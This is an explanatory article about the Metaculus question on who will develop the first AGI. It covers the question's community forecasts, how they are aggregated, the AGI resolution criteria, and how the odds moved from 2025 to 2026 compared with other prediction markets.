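# The Metaculus question on who will develop the first artificial general intelligence

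## What the question asks and how to read its forecast

"Who will develop the first artificial general intelligence?" is a question on Metaculus, a public forecasting website. People who answer it divide 100% among a handful of named companies and an option called "Other", which wins if the first developer is none of the organizations listed. Metaculus combines their answers into a single forecast, the community prediction. The latest dated percentages are from 7 June 2026, when the question had 78 forecasters. They appear in the list of similar questions beside Metaculus' *Will a major AI lab claim in 2025 that they have developed AGI?*

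| Option | Community prediction, 7 June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Alphabet (parent company of Google) | 33.1% |
| Anthropic | 26.4% |
| OpenAI | 21.6% |
| "Other" | 10.5% |
| Two options with no visible name | 8.4% together (the remainder) |

Metaculus listed 98 forecasters on the question by 26 October 2026, but the listing gives no percentages. The June figures are therefore the ones to quote, along with their date.

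### The site, the question and the word "AGI"

The physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin started Metaculus. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* explains that anyone can sign up and forecast. Users enter a probability directly, and the site scores them once the outcome is clear. Metaculus is therefore not a prediction market, though people often call it one. On a prediction market, users buy and sell shares in an outcome, and the price serves as the forecast.

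Alphabet's 33.1% is a middle value of the probabilities that 78 forecasters gave it, not the share of forecasters who picked it. The figure would look the same whether all of them gave Alphabet about a third or their estimates varied widely around that value.

Metaculus' *Who will develop the first artificial general intelligence?* (2025) opened on 7 August 2025. It closes to new forecasts on 31 December 2075 and is scheduled to resolve on 1 January 2076. In mid-November 2025 its page showed 61 forecasters and three comments. The author's name was blank, so it is unclear whether a staff member or an ordinary user wrote the question. An October 2026 listing showed 98 forecasters, which is few by the site's standards. Metaculus' question on when the first general AI system will arrive had about 1,900 in the same listing.

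Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, loosely means an AI that can do the whole range of intellectual work people do, but there is little agreement on a more precise definition. *Even after GPT-4, AI researchers forecasted a 50% chance* describes an October 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers that used two wordings most people would treat as near-synonyms. The researchers' forecast reached 50% by 2047 for AI able to do any "task" a human can do, but not until 2116, 69 years later, for AI able to do any "occupation".

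On Metaculus, AGI means whatever a question's resolution criteria say it means. These are the written rules that decide which answer counts as correct. Other definitions differ. *Who Will Be the First to Reveal Human-Level AGI?*, a question on the play-money prediction market Manifold, requires an AI to do almost all human cognitive tasks at least as well as a median professional, but it doesn't require a robot body. *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, from the research firm Forrester, says AGI already exists under criteria the firm wrote in August 2025. If Metaculus used those criteria, its question would already have an answer.

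### How a multiple-choice forecast works

The question uses Metaculus's multiple choice format. The launch post, *Metaculus introduces multiple choice questions*, gives the winner of a presidential election as the typical subject, because there are many candidates and exactly one wins. A forecaster assigns each option a probability between 0.1% and 99.9%, and the probabilities must add up to 100%. If a draft adds up to 98.5%, the "Auto-sum" button spreads the missing 1.5% over the options in proportion.

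Because the probabilities must add up to 100%, a forecaster who raises Anthropic's has to lower another option's. A company's probability can therefore fall in a month when nothing bad happened to it. Metaculus also has a format called a question group, in which each company would get a separate yes-or-no question and the community's probabilities could add up to 90% or 130%.

The June 2026 figures show six options, four of them named. The question also had six options in November 2025, when it appeared in the list of similar questions beside RyanBeck's 2024 question about labs claiming AGI. That list showed Alphabet, OpenAI, Anthropic and "3 others". The website uses "3 others" as a label for options it has no room to display, and it is easy to confuse with the real option "Other".

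The public copies don't identify the two unnamed options, though Meta and xAI, or perhaps a Chinese lab, would be natural guesses. Any organization outside the top three is either included in "Other", at 10.5%, or is one of these two options, which share 8.4%. In June 2026, the community prediction therefore gave no such organization more than 10.5%, and all of them together no more than 18.9%. For DeepSeek, for example, the public copies show only that its chances were put at 10.5% or less.

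Besides start-ups, "Other" would include any state laboratory without its own option. On a separate question, 97 forecasters put the chance that the first AGI group will be part of a government project at 11%, as of October 2026. That figure isn't directly comparable with the share for "Other", since a company with its own option could be working inside a government project. Metaculus can also add or remove options while a question is open, and a company that got its own option next year would presumably take some of its share from "Other".

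### From 78 forecasts to one

According to its FAQ, Metaculus uses only each person's latest forecast when it combines forecasts. It orders these from oldest to newest and gives the newer ones more weight. The nth forecast gets a weight proportional to e^√n, where e is about 2.718.

Metaculus then calculates a weighted median for each option. For Alphabet, for example, it sorts everyone's probabilities from lowest to highest and adds up their weights in that order. The median is the probability at which the running total passes half the total weight. Medians calculated separately for six options rarely add up to exactly 100%, so Metaculus finally scales them all by the same factor to make them do so.

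Five invented forecasters and three invented firms show the whole procedure. Ruth forecast first and Luis last.

| Forecaster | Share of weight | Firm A | Firm B | Firm C | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 9.3% | 50% | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| Omar | 14.1% | 40% | 25% | 25% | 10% |
| Jin | 19.3% | 35% | 20% | 30% | 15% |
| Petra | 25.3% | 25% | 45% | 20% | 10% |
| Luis | 32.0% | 30% | 40% | 10% | 20% |
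| **Weighted median** | | 30% | 40% | 20% | 15% |
| **After scaling to 100%** | | 28.6% | 38.1% | 19.0% | 14.3% |

For Firm A, the lowest forecast is Petra's 25%, which carries 25.3% of the weight. Adding the next lowest, Luis's 30%, brings the total weight to 57.3%, which is more than half, so the median is 30%. The four medians add up to 105%, and dividing each by 1.05 gives the bottom row.

If every forecaster counted equally, the medians would be 35%, 25%, 20% and 10%, and after scaling Firm A would lead Firm B by 38.9% to 27.8%. With the weights, Firm B leads by almost ten points. The forecasts are the same in both calculations, but the weighted one gives more influence to the two most recent forecasters, who favor Firm B.

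The effect is milder on the real question, but still present. If all 78 forecasts still stood in June 2026, the newest eleven carried just over half the weight. As a rough rule, it takes new forecasts from about the square root of the number of forecasters to change the community prediction substantially, which is nine people out of 78 or ten out of 98. Ten people with strong opinions could easily close the 6.7-point gap between Alphabet and Anthropic in an afternoon.

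A single forecaster with an extreme view has much less influence. Someone who gives OpenAI 99% raises its median no more than someone with the same weight whose forecast is just above the median, though the 99% forecast also pulls down the other five options. Metaculus excludes bots from the community prediction by default, so they can't flood it either.

Metaculus weights forecasts by their order, not their age, so if nobody updated the question for half a year, the newest forecasts would keep their full weight. Metaculus also withdraws a forecast automatically after 10% of the question's lifetime, unless the forecaster renews it or has changed the setting. That period is three days for a month-long question but about five years for this one, so a forecast made in the opening week of August 2025 can stand until August 2030 without the forecaster looking at it again. By then it will have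 very little weight if many other people have made forecasts since.

### What a 33% leader means

The forecast gave Alphabet a 33.1% chance of being first, which leaves a 66.9% chance, or about two in three, that someone else will be. Alphabet will therefore probably not be first, according to the forecast. Anthropic and OpenAI together stood at 48.0%, well above Alphabet. A headline saying that forecasters expect Alphabet to win the AGI race would be misleading, because they think it is only a bit more likely to win than any one rival.

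Alphabet's 33% can be compared with the forecast of a person who knows nothing and gives every option the same probability. With six options, that is 16.7% each, and Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* uses this forecast as its zero point. Alphabet has twice that probability, while OpenAI, at 21.6%, is only about five points above it. The comparison is crude because one of the six options, "Other", covers every other organization on Earth, but it does show that the forecasters are far from settling on any one developer.

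The 33% figure is also hard to refute. If forecasters are well calibrated, events they give a 33% chance happen about 33% of the time, so favourites at this level should lose about two times in three. The first AGI arrives only once, so the result won't prove the forecast right or wrong, whether Alphabet or Anthropic builds it.

### Whether AGI has to arrive at all

The question resolves when something meets its criteria, even if that happens long before the 2075 closing date. If a lab passed the test in 2029, Metaculus would settle the question then. The closing date is distant so that the question doesn't expire first, not because Metaculus expects a fifty-year wait. Metaculus says its listed resolution dates are often just guesses.

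The public copies of the question page omit the resolution criteria, so it is unclear how the question would resolve if there is still no AGI by the end of 2075. Multiple-choice options are supposed to cover every possibility, but none of the four visible ones is "nobody". One of the two unnamed options could be, in which case forecasters gave it at most 8.4% in June 2026. If neither is, Metaculus might annul the question, which means closing it with no correct answer and scoring no one. Forecasters would then have no reason to reserve probability for a world without AGI, and the 33.1% for Alphabet would best be read as its chance of being first if AGI arrives by the end of 2075. Alternatively, the rules might count the absence of AGI as "Other", and part of that option's 10.5% would then be the probability that nobody develops AGI in time.

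Whether forecasters set aside some probability for AGI not arriving by the end of 2075 makes little difference. In October 2026, the question about AGI's arrival date had a median of 8 November 2030, with the middle half of the forecast running from March 2028 to October 2036. Forecasters therefore put a quarter of their probability after October 2036, and only part of that quarter can fall after 2075. In February 2025, the last bracket on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), for dates after Christmas 2199, held 1.7%. About 5% seems a fair guess for AGI not arriving by the end of 2075, allowing for the chance that the two questions test for AGI differently. If forecasters had set aside that 5%, Alphabet's chance given that AGI does arrive would be 33.1% divided by 0.95, or 34.8%, a smaller shift than a few new forecasters could cause.

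Voting on the Manifold question closes at the end of 2029, and if no human-level AGI has appeared by 2030, the prize goes to whoever has made the most progress. Its percentages are therefore partly a forecast of who will be ahead at the end of the decade, whether or not AGI has arrived, and aren't directly comparable with the Metaculus figures.

The long window affects the Metaculus numbers more than the risk of no AGI does. The numbers combine forecasts for every possible arrival date, and on the October 2026 figures, a quarter of the probability is on dates at least ten years away. Anthropic did not exist ten years before that listing. A forecaster who expects AGI in 2028 has good reason to consider closely which lab has the best model today, but one who expects it in 2045 can agree about today's ranking and still put 40% on "Other".

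## Deciding which organization was first

The saved copy of Metaculus' question on who will develop the first AGI does not include resolution criteria or fine print, so it is unclear what would count as AGI or how Metaculus would choose between two companies that both said they had it.

The question probably uses the test from the AGI-date question, because that test is the site's main published definition of AGI. In its lists, Metaculus also shortens the AGI-date question's title to "Date of Artificial General Intelligence", which uses the same term as the first-AGI question. But Metaculus has an easier test, with no robot, for its question about "weakly general" AI. If the first-AGI question used that test, it could resolve years sooner. Readers can check the criteria on the live page before relying on the forecast.

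### The AGI-date test

Metaculus defines a general AI system as a single unified software system that can do everything in this table.

| Part | What the system must do |
|---|---|
| Knowledge | Average at least 90% across the subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam |
| Programming | Solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming exam, on the first try |
| Conversation | Pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio |
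| Robotics | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or an equivalent, from instructions written for people |

Metaculus still had the question open in early December 2026. The two written exams are now the easy parts.

MMLU covers 57 subjects, and anyone with access to a model can run the test on it. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 88.7% in 2024, and the company's o1 passed 90% later that year, so the average is no longer much of an obstacle. Errors in the answer key are a bigger one. Aryo Gema and colleagues rechecked a sample of questions in 2024 and estimated that 6.5% of MMLU contains errors, so a model that answered every question correctly might score only about 94%.

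The errors are worst in virology, where Gema and colleagues found problems in 57% of the questions they checked. The rules used to require at least 75% in every subject as well as the 90% average, so a model with perfect knowledge of virology could have failed because of these errors. The copy of the rules in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, saved on 15 March 2026, has only the average. It is unclear why Metaculus dropped the 75% minimum, but the virology questions would have been a good reason. Descriptions of the test that still include the minimum appear to be out of date.

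On APPS, a model gets one attempt at each problem, and its program has to pass every test case. GPT-4 has a published score of 22%, but OpenAI released it in 2023, so that score is no guide to current models. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, describes a video in which OpenAI's newest model at the time built a 3D game while handling other tasks. A model that can do that should be able to solve interview-level problems. But labs have mostly moved on to harder benchmarks, so an outsider might have to run APPS. Faulty test cases could also be a problem, because if those for more than 300 of the 3,000 interview-level problems in the test set reject correct programs, even a perfect programmer would score below 90%.

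Both exams have been public for years, and models have probably seen many of the answers in training. The published criteria don't exclude such models.

The Turing test is harder to arrange. Human judges talk to a person and a machine without knowing which is which, and "adversarial" means that they ask difficult questions to try to expose the machine. The machine only has to pass once, as long as Metaculus' administrators consider the test well designed. The criteria don't specify how many judges there must be or what share of them the machine must fool. In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that judges took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of tests. Those tests were five-minute conversations in text only, while the Metaculus question requires a two-hour test with expert judges, images and audio.

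A judge can also easily identify the machine by asking for something that AI companies forbid their models to say, since the machine will politely refuse. To pass, a developer would probably have to build a version that swears on request and lies about being human, and no company has much commercial reason to do so. No one is obliged to hold the test, either. A test might take place to settle a bet between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor, which calls for two-hour interviews by 2029. Metaculus would then have to decide whether that test was similar enough to its own.

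Robotics is the most obvious gap between current AI and the full test. The tester may give the AI whatever arms and grippers it needs, and one successful build is enough, but no robot is known to have managed it. The achievements Fried lists for GPT-6 Astra are all on a screen, including an animated car transmission made in design software. Assembling a real kit means handling small parts in the right order, and an early mistake can ruin a later step. Administrators would also have to judge what counts as an equivalent kit and how well the finished car has to fit together.

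Finally, one system has to do all of this. It should be able to explain its reasoning on an exam question, for example, or name the parts it is handling while it builds the car. This requirement is meant to exclude a bundle of specialist programs, but the boundary is unclear. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5, from 2025, uses one model to plan a task and another to move the robot. A successor with the same design would probably count as unified, because the two models work closely together and the planner can describe the job, though an administrator could reasonably disagree.

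### From a passed test to a winner

Whoever resolves the first-AGI question has to decide whether a system met the test, then on what date, then who developed it.

For the AGI-date question, Metaculus accepts whichever of three kinds of evidence comes first:

- Someone demonstrates a system that meets all the criteria.
- The developers make a "confident credible statement" that an existing system can meet them.
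- A committee decides by majority vote. Its members are the question's author and two AI experts whom the author chooses.

A system can therefore meet the standard without anyone having it assemble the model Ferrari. This gets around the problem that nobody may want to stage the tests, but it also makes the standard weaker than it looks. A trusted lab could qualify with a press release, as long as the release said that its system could assemble the car.

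The date that counts is the first day on which a talk, press release, paper or other public report describes the system and its capabilities, even if the verdict comes much later. Suppose OpenAI publishes a paper about a system on 3 March, Anthropic demonstrates all the required abilities in June, and the committee decides in November that OpenAI's system had met the test. OpenAI was then first, with a date of 3 March, although most people would have thought from June to November that Anthropic was.

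The rules for the AGI-date question don't help with the last decision, because that question is only about when AGI will arrive. They don't cover joint work, takeovers or borrowed parts. Unless the fine print of the first-AGI question does, an administrator will have to interpret the word "develop".

### Hard cases

The date rule settles most disputes about timing. One lab's press release on Tuesday would beat another lab's demonstration the next day, as long as Metaculus accepted the press release as credible. Metaculus has published no tiebreak for two announcements on the same day. It could go by the hour, or annul the question if it couldn't tell who was first.

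A lab might also have AGI for a year before telling anyone. Under the date rule, a rival that made its AGI public sooner would be first. However, the first-AGI question asks who will "develop" AGI, and a lab with good records could argue that it had done so before its rival. Two Manifold questions avoid this dispute. *Who Will Be the First to Reveal Human-Level AGI?* is about revealing AGI, and *By which years will AGI be released (Hendrycks definition >95%)?* counts a system only once outside customers can use it.

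Some traders have bet on the possibility of a secret winner. In Manifold's *Will it be public knowledge by EOY 2025*, they bet on whether it would come out that a major lab had believed it had AGI before October 2023. A saved copy of the market shows 159 traders and a 5% chance.

Disputes about credit depend much more on judgement. If Anthropic's model built the car with another company's robot arms, Anthropic would probably win, because the test is for a software system and the arms count as equipment. The result would be less clear if the robot maker had trained its own AI to control the arms. The combination might not count as one unified system, and then nobody would have passed. If it did count, two companies would have developed it, but only one option can win. A similar dispute would arise if a start-up took a model published by DeepSeek and trained it further until it passed.

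Microsoft is a major shareholder in OpenAI, so the rival Manifold question lists "OpenAI/Microsoft" as a single option, whereas Metaculus lists OpenAI by itself. Owning shares in a developer shouldn't count as developing AGI. If it did, Alphabet, a large investor in Anthropic, would share the credit for a win by Anthropic. A more serious dispute would arise if Microsoft itself built the system on top of an OpenAI model.

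SpaceX has taken over xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. If xAI is one of the options whose names aren't visible, Metaculus would presumably treat SpaceX's AI division as the same developer. The Manifold question already covers this case with an option for "xAI or another Elon Musk-led AI initiative".

A merger between two companies listed as answers would be harder to resolve. Manifold's *Who will lead the AGI race end of 2025?* provided for splitting the result between them, but a Metaculus multiple-choice question has only one correct answer. If Alphabet bought Anthropic, an administrator would have to choose one, most sensibly based on whose team had built the system.

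How to count a nationalized lab depends largely on what the government does with it. If OpenAI came under federal control but kept its name, staff and models, it would be natural to count it as OpenAI. A new national laboratory with researchers from several companies would fit better under "Other". The Manifold question has an option for governments, but none of the four visible options on Metaculus is for governments.

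### Tests that need only an announcement

Some questions avoid most of these problems because they depend only on whether someone has claimed to have AGI. Kalshi, an exchange where people bet real money on events, has a market on whether any company will announce AGI before 2031. According to Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?*, a listing in a cryptocurrency wallet, the company must officially and explicitly state that it has achieved or developed AGI. Calling a system "AGI-like" or "AGI-level" isn't enough. In June 2026, traders put the chance of such an announcement at 64% before 2029 and 73% before 2031. Kalshi also has a market on OpenAI alone. Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* lists OpenAI as the only source for deciding the outcome.

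Metaculus' question on whether a major AI lab would claim in 2025 to have developed AGI resolved No, as did its question on whether OpenAI would claim that GPT-5 was AGI within 30 days of its release. An earlier version of the first question stood at 1% in November 2025, with 371 forecasters, though by then the year was almost over. Late that year, The Information reported that the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket put the chance of OpenAI announcing AGI in 2026 at 11% to 15%.

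OpenAI came close to declaring AGI at the launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Fried reports that its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left it to users to decide whether Astra qualified. He ended with "Welcome to the AGI era." *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes another account of the briefing, in which a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI. Brockman replied that the term was no longer a contractual trigger, a reference to OpenAI's earlier agreement with Microsoft, and called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

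Whether that counts as an official announcement is debatable. On a strict reading it doesn't, because Brockman gave a personal opinion and didn't make a formal declaration when a reporter asked for one. But Brockman is the company's president and was speaking at its own press briefing, so a trader who had bet on an announcement could argue that it counts. It is unclear how Kalshi ruled. The AGI-date question is easier here, because Brockman's reported remarks contain no claim that Astra could meet the test, including the part that involves a car.

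Three days later Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived." Forrester reports that he was referring to Astra. The post shouldn't count under Kalshi's rules, because Huang wasn't saying that Nvidia had achieved AGI.

It matters who makes the claim. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will any national government publicly declare that artificial general intelligence* asked about declarations by the end of July 2026 and did not count companies' statements about themselves. A formal announcement by a US official that OpenAI had achieved AGI would have been enough for a yes.

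Announcements are a poor way to decide which organization was first, because a cautious lab could build the better system and still lose to a rival that was more willing to announce success. They are easy to check, but they are better suited to a question about what companies will say.

### Whether AGI should need a robot

The robotics requirement is open to a fair objection. An AI that could do every office job but couldn't assemble a model car would fail the AGI-date test, even though it would transform the economy and be AGI in the everyday sense of the word.

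A demanding test also doesn't have to involve a robot. Dan Hendrycks, who led the work on both MMLU and APPS, has since proposed an "AGI score" with several colleagues. It is the average of ten equally weighted categories of mental ability, with the level of a well-educated adult as the target. According to Manifold, GPT-4 scores 27% and GPT-5 58%, and Manifold's market requires more than 95%. This test is closer to the usual meaning of AGI, although Hendrycks and his colleagues or a credible third party would still have to do the scoring.

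Other critics think the AGI-date test is too easy. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* asks whether its author will find it absurd to call the passing system AGI. A saved copy shows a 76% chance, but this is weak evidence because only seven traders took part, using play money. The worry is reasonable, since a system could pass the exams, fool the judges and build the car, yet be unable to run a company or develop a new medicine.

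The best argument for the test comes from September 2026, when Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, complained that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", as Forrester reports. A video of a robot building a Ferrari from a kit would be evidence, and people who disagree about what intelligence is could still agree on whether the robot had assembled the car.

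The drawback is that the official winner may not be the company most people remember as first. A lab whose model took over most office work in 2028 could lose to one whose robot finished assembling the model car in 2030. If the first-AGI question uses this test, each company's percentage is its chance of being first to pass all of it, including the robot task.

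## How the forecast has moved

Metaculus opened the first-AGI question on 7 August 2025. In every saved copy of the question page that shows percentages, Alphabet leads and OpenAI has between 21% and 22%. The main change is Anthropic's rise from about 18% in November 2025 to 26.4% in June 2026.

The only forecasts from earlier years are on different questions. A chart that joined them to the Metaculus figures would show jumps caused only by the change of question.

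### Before August 2025

Since November 2021, Metaculus users have been forecasting what kind of organization will develop the first AGI. *Will the research group that is responsible for developing the first AGI* (2021) asks whether that group will be part of a for-profit corporation. Other versions ask about a government project, a non-profit, a nationalized organization and, in one written by a user called MaxR, a university.

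| Kind of group | Late 2024 | July 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| For-profit corporation | 89% | 90% | 87% |
| Nationalized organization | 12% | not found | not found |
| Government project | 10% | 11% | 11% |
| Non-profit corporation | 10% | 8% | not found |
| University | 4% | not found | not found |

The late 2024 column adds up to 125% because these are separate yes-or-no questions and one group can fit several descriptions. For example, a nationalized lab might also be a government project, and OpenAI at the time was a company controlled by a non-profit.

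The for-profit figure has hardly moved in two years, but that may be partly because the question has drawn little new attention. It had 125 forecasters in October 2025, and Metaculus listed 129 a year later.

Forecasts are noticeably different on a similar Metaculus question, *What type of research group will develop the first transformative AI?* (2023). In July 2025, forecasters gave for-profit groups 76% and governments 15%. "Transformative AI" usually means AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Forecasters may think governments will have taken a bigger role by the time it is developed, or they may just give governments a higher probability when all six kinds of group are listed side by side.

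The oldest of these percentages are from October 2024, almost two years after OpenAI released ChatGPT. A small poll on the forum LessWrong recorded opinion around the time of that release. *Poll results on AGI* reports that 74 people voted over about a month. 75% agreed that corporate or academic labs would probably build AGI before any state did, and 65% thought that a leading lab was most likely to be first but that a smaller group was still a plausible winner. Those figures are shares of voters, not probabilities, and neither statement names a lab.

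Manifold had markets on named labs in those years, but they weren't about who would be first to AGI. One of them, *What will be the top-3 AI labs in 2023?*, resolved based on Twitter buzz and search trends. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, received 30% of the payout, while DeepMind and Anthropic received nothing.

Another market, on who would lead the AGI race at the end of 2025, was already running in November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. One trader on Manifold commented that OpenAI had been the clear leader until a week earlier, but that Microsoft, which had just hired Altman, was now the obvious leader. Altman returned to OpenAI within days. The only available odds are from April 2025, when OpenAI had 32%, Google 17% and Anthropic 14%.

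This record has no forecasts from 2022 to 2024 of which named lab would develop AGI first, so it can't show how ChatGPT or GPT-4 changed those odds. Such forecasts may still exist, possibly among the 56 questions in Metaculus' *AGI Outcomes* (2023) series, which the public copy doesn't list.

The earliest odds on the right subject are from April 2025, on Manifold's *Who Will Be the First to Reveal Human-Level AGI?*

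| Option | April 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI/Microsoft | 31% | 29% |
| Google | 20% | 24% |
| Anthropic | 16% | 12% |
| xAI or another Musk-led AI company | 12% | 10% |
| Another company | 10% | 10% |
| A government | 9% | 9% |
| Meta | 1.2% | 6% |
| University, non-profit or independent researcher | 0.9% | 0.7% |

OpenAI's lead over Google shrank from eleven points to five, and Anthropic lost a quarter of its share. Meta's share rose fivefold, possibly because it had spent the summer hiring researchers away from its rivals. But the market had only 51 traders in April and 60 in November, so one or two people with enough play money could have caused the rise.

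### The Metaculus figures

Four saved copies show percentages for the first-AGI question. The first could be from either 15 August or 14 November 2025.

| Date | Forecasters | Alphabet | OpenAI | Anthropic | Other three options together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 August or 14 November 2025 | 61 | 34.6% | 21.2% | 18.2% | 26.0% |
| About 20 November 2025 | 61 | 35.2% | 21.5% | 17.7% | 25.6% |
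| 31 March 2026 | not found | 33.3% | 21.5% | 20.5% | 24.7% |
| 7 June 2026 | 78 | 33.1% | 21.6% | 26.4% | 18.9% |

The last column combines "Other" with the two options whose names aren't visible. On 31 March, "Other" had 14% and the two unnamed options had 10.7% between them. By 7 June these had fallen to 10.5% and 8.4%.

At first, Anthropic's gain came mostly from Alphabet, the leader. Between November and March, Anthropic rose 2.8 points, while Alphabet fell 1.9 and the three smaller options together fell 0.9.

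Anthropic's gain of 5.9 points between March and June, by contrast, came mostly from "Other", which lost 3.5 points, and the two unnamed options, which together lost 2.3. Alphabet lost 0.2. OpenAI gained 0.1, but Anthropic still overtook it.

Alphabet and OpenAI held steady as Anthropic rose, and the remaining options took the whole loss. If forecasters had only raised their estimates for Anthropic, scaling the total to 100% would have shrunk every other option by the same proportion, leaving Alphabet at 30.8%, OpenAI at 19.9% and "Other" at 13.0%.

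Anthropic caught up with the other two leading companies, and the three companies' combined probability rose from 74.4% in November to 81.1% in June. That left less for Meta, xAI, the Chinese labs or a still-unknown start-up.

The median forecaster for "Other" may be a different person from the median forecaster for Anthropic, so the change in the totals doesn't show that any individual moved 3.5 points from one to the other.

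### New models and the forecast

Metaculus opened the question on 7 August 2025, the same day that OpenAI released GPT-5, so there is no earlier forecast to compare with those made after the release.

Gemini 3 is a better test, because Google released it on 18 November 2025, between the first two copies. The first copy has two possible dates, both before the release, and shows Alphabet at 34.6%. The second, from about two days after the release, shows Alphabet at 35.2%. That is a rise of only 0.6 points, and OpenAI rose by 0.3 over the same period. Alphabet's lead didn't depend on Gemini 3, although forecasters may have needed more than two days to react.

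The forecast appears to match the news most closely in spring 2026. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, initially only for selected organizations, and by 7 June Anthropic's share of the forecast had jumped. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (2026) describes a change of mood at about the same time: OpenAI looked unstoppable until the fall of 2025, then Google became the lab to beat, and by spring Anthropic, whose coding tool had gone viral, had overtaken OpenAI in revenue from businesses.

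Mythos may well have helped raise Anthropic's share, but the figures can't separate its effect from that of the coding tool or the revenue, because all three fall within or near a single ten-week gap between two copies. The share could have jumped the day after the Mythos announcement, crept up through May, or risen in the first days of April, before the announcement. OpenAI also released GPT-5.5 in late April, and Axios reports that it quickly ranked among the top models. If releases drove the forecast in any simple way, OpenAI's share should have risen too, but it barely changed.

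Forecasters also anticipate many releases. The Deep View's *Prediction markets* reported in late 2025 that bettors on Polymarket gave GPT-6 a 49% chance of launching by the end of June 2026. Someone who was counting on a strong GPT-6 would have had no reason to raise OpenAI's probability when the model came out in September. A release should move the forecast only if it is better or worse than people expected, or comes at a surprising time.

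Seventeen people joined the question between November 2025 and June 2026. Metaculus gives newer forecasts more weight, so if none of the first 61 forecasters had updated since November, the newcomers would have carried about 69% of the weight by June. In that case, Anthropic could have gained nearly nine points without anyone changing their mind, as long as the newcomers rated its chances higher than the earlier forecasters did.

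Because old forecasts stand for years, some of the first 61 people may not have thought about the question since GPT-5 was new. The lack of an update from them doesn't mean that they considered Mythos and saw no reason to change their forecasts.

With so few forecasters, the median can also move in steps, because people favor round numbers. If several forecasts in the middle of the list are at 20% and the next several are at 25%, a single newcomer can push the median from one to the other, and a reader who sees only the median will think opinion has shifted by five points.

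Comments could help explain why forecasters moved, but Metaculus showed only five on the question in June and seven in October, compared with 670 on the AGI-date question. The daily history on the question's live page would be the best evidence. A jump within a day or two of the Mythos announcement, with few new forecasters, would be good reason to attribute the change to Mythos. A slow climb as the number of forecasters grew would suggest that the newcomers caused it instead.

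### Why Manifold markets can disagree

In late 2025, The Information reported that two Manifold markets had Google DeepMind, Alphabet's AI lab, as the favorite to develop AGI first. That fits the Metaculus forecast, but in Manifold's market on who will reveal AGI first, OpenAI/Microsoft was still five points ahead in November. It is unclear which two markets The Information meant. Google may have taken the lead in the market on revealing AGI by the time of the report, or the report may have referred to other markets with different rules.

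Anyone can write a market on Manifold, and the rules can easily determine who the favorite is. Manifold's *Which AI will be the best at the end of 2025?* used a leaderboard on which people compare chatbots' answers. In December 2025, Google was at 82%, OpenAI at 12% and Anthropic at 1%. The market was about to close and depended only on which company led that leaderboard on one day, so Anthropic's 1% doesn't measure its chance of being first to AGI.

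Traders betting on announcements ranked the labs differently. In May 2026, those on Manifold's *AI Singularity (props)* gave Anthropic, xAI and OpenAI a 14% chance each of officially claiming AGI before 2027, and gave Google DeepMind, the favorite in the leaderboard market, 12%. With only 11 traders, the difference means very little. Each lab is a separate bet, so all four could make the claim or none could.

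Two markets can have different favorites even when everyone's beliefs are the same. For example, a hypothetical trader might think there is a 50% chance of AGI before 2030. If it comes that soon, she gives OpenAI a 40% chance of being first and Google 30%. If it comes later, she gives Google 45% and OpenAI 20%, because Google has the money for a long race. She should favor OpenAI on a market that covers only AGI before 2030, but on one that waits for AGI however long it takes, she should put Google at 37.5% and OpenAI at 30%.

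Now suppose the market follows the rule in *Who Will Be the First to Reveal Human-Level AGI?* and resolves to whoever has made the most progress if there is no AGI by 2030. She thinks OpenAI has a 35% chance of being ahead at that point and Google has a 30% chance. OpenAI becomes the favorite, with 37.5% to Google's 30%, even though she hasn't changed her mind about either company.

The definition of AGI also matters. *Forecasting AGI*, a survey of AGI markets from early 2025, found that Manifold traders gave AGI a 47% chance of arriving before 2028, while the Metaculus forecast gave it a 50% chance of arriving by about the middle of 2030. The survey suggests the rules may explain the gap, because the Metaculus test includes robotics and Manifold's doesn't. If the first-AGI question uses the same test, the robotics requirement may also partly explain why Alphabet does better on Metaculus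 than on Manifold, since Google DeepMind has a robotics program and Anthropic is much better known for software.

On a large exchange, traders would close any price gap that the markets' rules didn't justify by buying in the cheaper market and selling in the more expensive one. On Manifold, they would have to tie up play money, possibly until 2030, to correct a difference of a few points, so it isn't surprising that some gaps stay open.

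### After June 2026

The latest percentages found for the first-AGI question are from 7 June 2026, and there is good reason to think they have changed since. Twenty more people had joined by 26 October. If the first 78 did not update their forecasts, those twenty carried about 70% of the weight in the combined forecast by then, so the June figures could be well out of date.

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) shows that by 24 October Google had also released Gemini 4 Argon, and Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5.

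Meanwhile, the median forecast on the much larger AGI-date question moved about two years earlier in under five months, from December 2032 in June to 8 November 2030 in October. An earlier date should help the companies that are ahead now, since everyone else has less time to catch up. On that reasoning, "Other" should have kept falling after June.

But some news favored the outsiders. According to AI Forecast Ledger, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, scored 55 on an independent index in October, while GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 all scored 53. Only Opus 5.5 scored higher. A forecaster impressed by that result would have had to raise the probability of "Other" or one of the two unnamed options.

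## Making an estimate and checking it

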